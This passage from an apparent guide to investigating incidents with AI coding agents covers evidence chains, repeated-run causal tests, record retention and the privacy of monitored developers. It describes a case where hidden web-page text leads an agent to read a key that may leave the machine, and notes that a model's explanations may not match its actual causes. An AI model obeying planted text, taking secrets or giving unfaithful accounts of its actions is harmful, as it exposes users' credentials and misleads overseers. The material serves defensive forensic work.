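|---|---|---|
| Process 4140 ran `stamp.py` | The exec record, the process's start time and a hash of the script | A later process reused the number, or someone changed the script afterwards |
| It read the key | A successful open, and a read of 411 bytes from the same handle | It read only part of the file, or the handle referred to a different file |
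| The agent caused the read | Process lineage, the record of who wrote `stamp.py`, and the model's replies | A package supplied the script, which would have run for anyone who typed `make` |
| The key left the machine | The content sent, or a later login with the key from elsewhere | The script sent a fingerprint or a signature |
| Someone intended the theft | The user's request, the text the agent read and the origin of the script | The agent wrongly concluded that the release needed proof of identity |

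Telemetry can firmly establish the first two claims. It is easy to forget to record the script's hash, because the exec record contains only the name `stamp.py`. Without the hash, an investigator who finds a file with that name a week later can't show that it is the one that ran.

The third claim is harder because "caused" can mean several things. Process lineage shows that the agent's command led to the read, but not that the agent wrote the script or that the read depended on anything the agent decided. Matching the model's replies to system events, as Zheng and colleagues do, can supply part of the missing evidence.

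An investigator can also test for a cause by repeating the task. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, warn that the same input need not produce the same trace, because the model's choices vary. One repeat in which the agent leaves the key alone therefore proves very little. Sardianos and colleagues propose many repeats in a simulated environment, using the recorded model version, settings and tool results. They measure the effect of an event *X* as

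*v*(*X*) = *P*(harm) − *P*(harm without *X*)

Suppose the investigator suspects that hidden text on a web page caused the agent to read a key. In repeat runs with a fake key in place, the agent reads the key in 18 of 20 runs with the text and 1 of 20 without it. The estimated effect is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.93. This would be strong evidence that the text can cause the read, but it would be good evidence about the original incident only if the repeat runs closely matched the original conditions.

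For the fourth claim, the records in the invented build are not enough, because the sensor did not capture what the script sent.

Anyone who claims intent has to specify whose, because the user, the agent and an outside attacker may each have wanted something different. Gruber and Hilgert describe the central problem as separating what the agent did from what the user "requested, knew, or intended". The agent's written reasoning is relevant, and in OpenAI's models it often described their plans openly. But Sardianos and colleagues point to evidence that a model's explanation may not match the causes of its behaviour, so they treat such explanations as something to investigate rather than as testimony.

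Uncertainty grows with each claim in the chain. If each of the five claims has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. An incident report should therefore stop at the last claim the evidence supports. In this case, it could state that a descendant of the agent read all 411 bytes of the key, connected to 203.0.113.40 a tenth of a second later and sent 1,130 bytes. It should add that the available records do not show whether those bytes included the key.

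The investigator should first collect the records that will disappear soonest. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw keeps conversation histories in the user's home directory but writes runtime logs to a temporary folder, which many systems clear on restart. Rebuilding an infected machine before copying such files may destroy the only evidence of what the agent read. The investigator should also hash each copied file and note who handled it, so that others can later check that nobody has changed it.

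### How long to keep the records

An organisation should keep records for as long as it might take to discover an incident. OpenAI took almost nine days to find the first compromise of Artifactory, and Anthropic disclosed its evaluation breaches at least three months after the first of them occurred. A company that deleted its records after 30 days could have investigated the first case but not the beginning of the second. Sardianos and colleagues also consider an adversary who waits until the records expire.

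The periods below are a reasonable starting point, but local law or a contract may require something different.

| Record | Suggested retention | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Captured prompts and file contents | 30 days | They are the most sensitive, and most become irrelevant quickly |
| Process starts, connections and reads of secrets | One year | Stolen keys can remain useful for years |
| Fingerprints, health messages and coverage results | At least as long as the records they support | Without them, an investigator can't judge the other records |
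| Evidence from an open incident | Until the case closes | Routine deletion has to stop when an investigation begins |

Keeping selected events for a year can be inexpensive. If a machine produces 200,000 such events a day at 500 bytes each, a year of records takes up about 37 gigabytes before compression.

Deleting sensitive content doesn't have to break the hash chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues store each event's content separately and put only its fingerprint in the chain. After the content is deleted, an auditor can still check that the event took place and where it came in the sequence, but not what it contained.

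### The privacy of the people recorded

A sensor that monitors an agent on a developer's laptop also records the developer's activity. Process and connection records can reveal when the developer works, which websites they visit and which personal files they open. Captured prompts may contain messages from colleagues or data about customers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a complete agent log as a high-value target for this reason, and recommends encrypting sensitive fields and limiting access to stated purposes.

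Attribution lets an operator collect less. The sensor can keep detailed records for an agent's descendants and, for other processes, only what an investigation is likely to need, such as reads of listed secrets and requests to services that start processes for an agent. But if the sensor fails to attribute an agent's process, as with the containers in the coverage test, it will keep only the less detailed record. An operator should therefore fix the main gaps in attribution before reducing what the sensor records for other processes.

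Encryption can limit what an auditor sees. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, derived from a key for the whole batch. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the other events. However, anyone who obtains the batch key, for instance through a court order, can read every event in the batch. Some details, such as the time and the name of the tool, remain unencrypted.

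Developers should know what the monitor collects, how long the company keeps it and who can search it. The archive should record every search, including who ran it and which incident justified it. The company should also rule out using the records to measure how hard people work. Using them that way would be unfair to developers and give them a reason to run agents on machines without a sensor.
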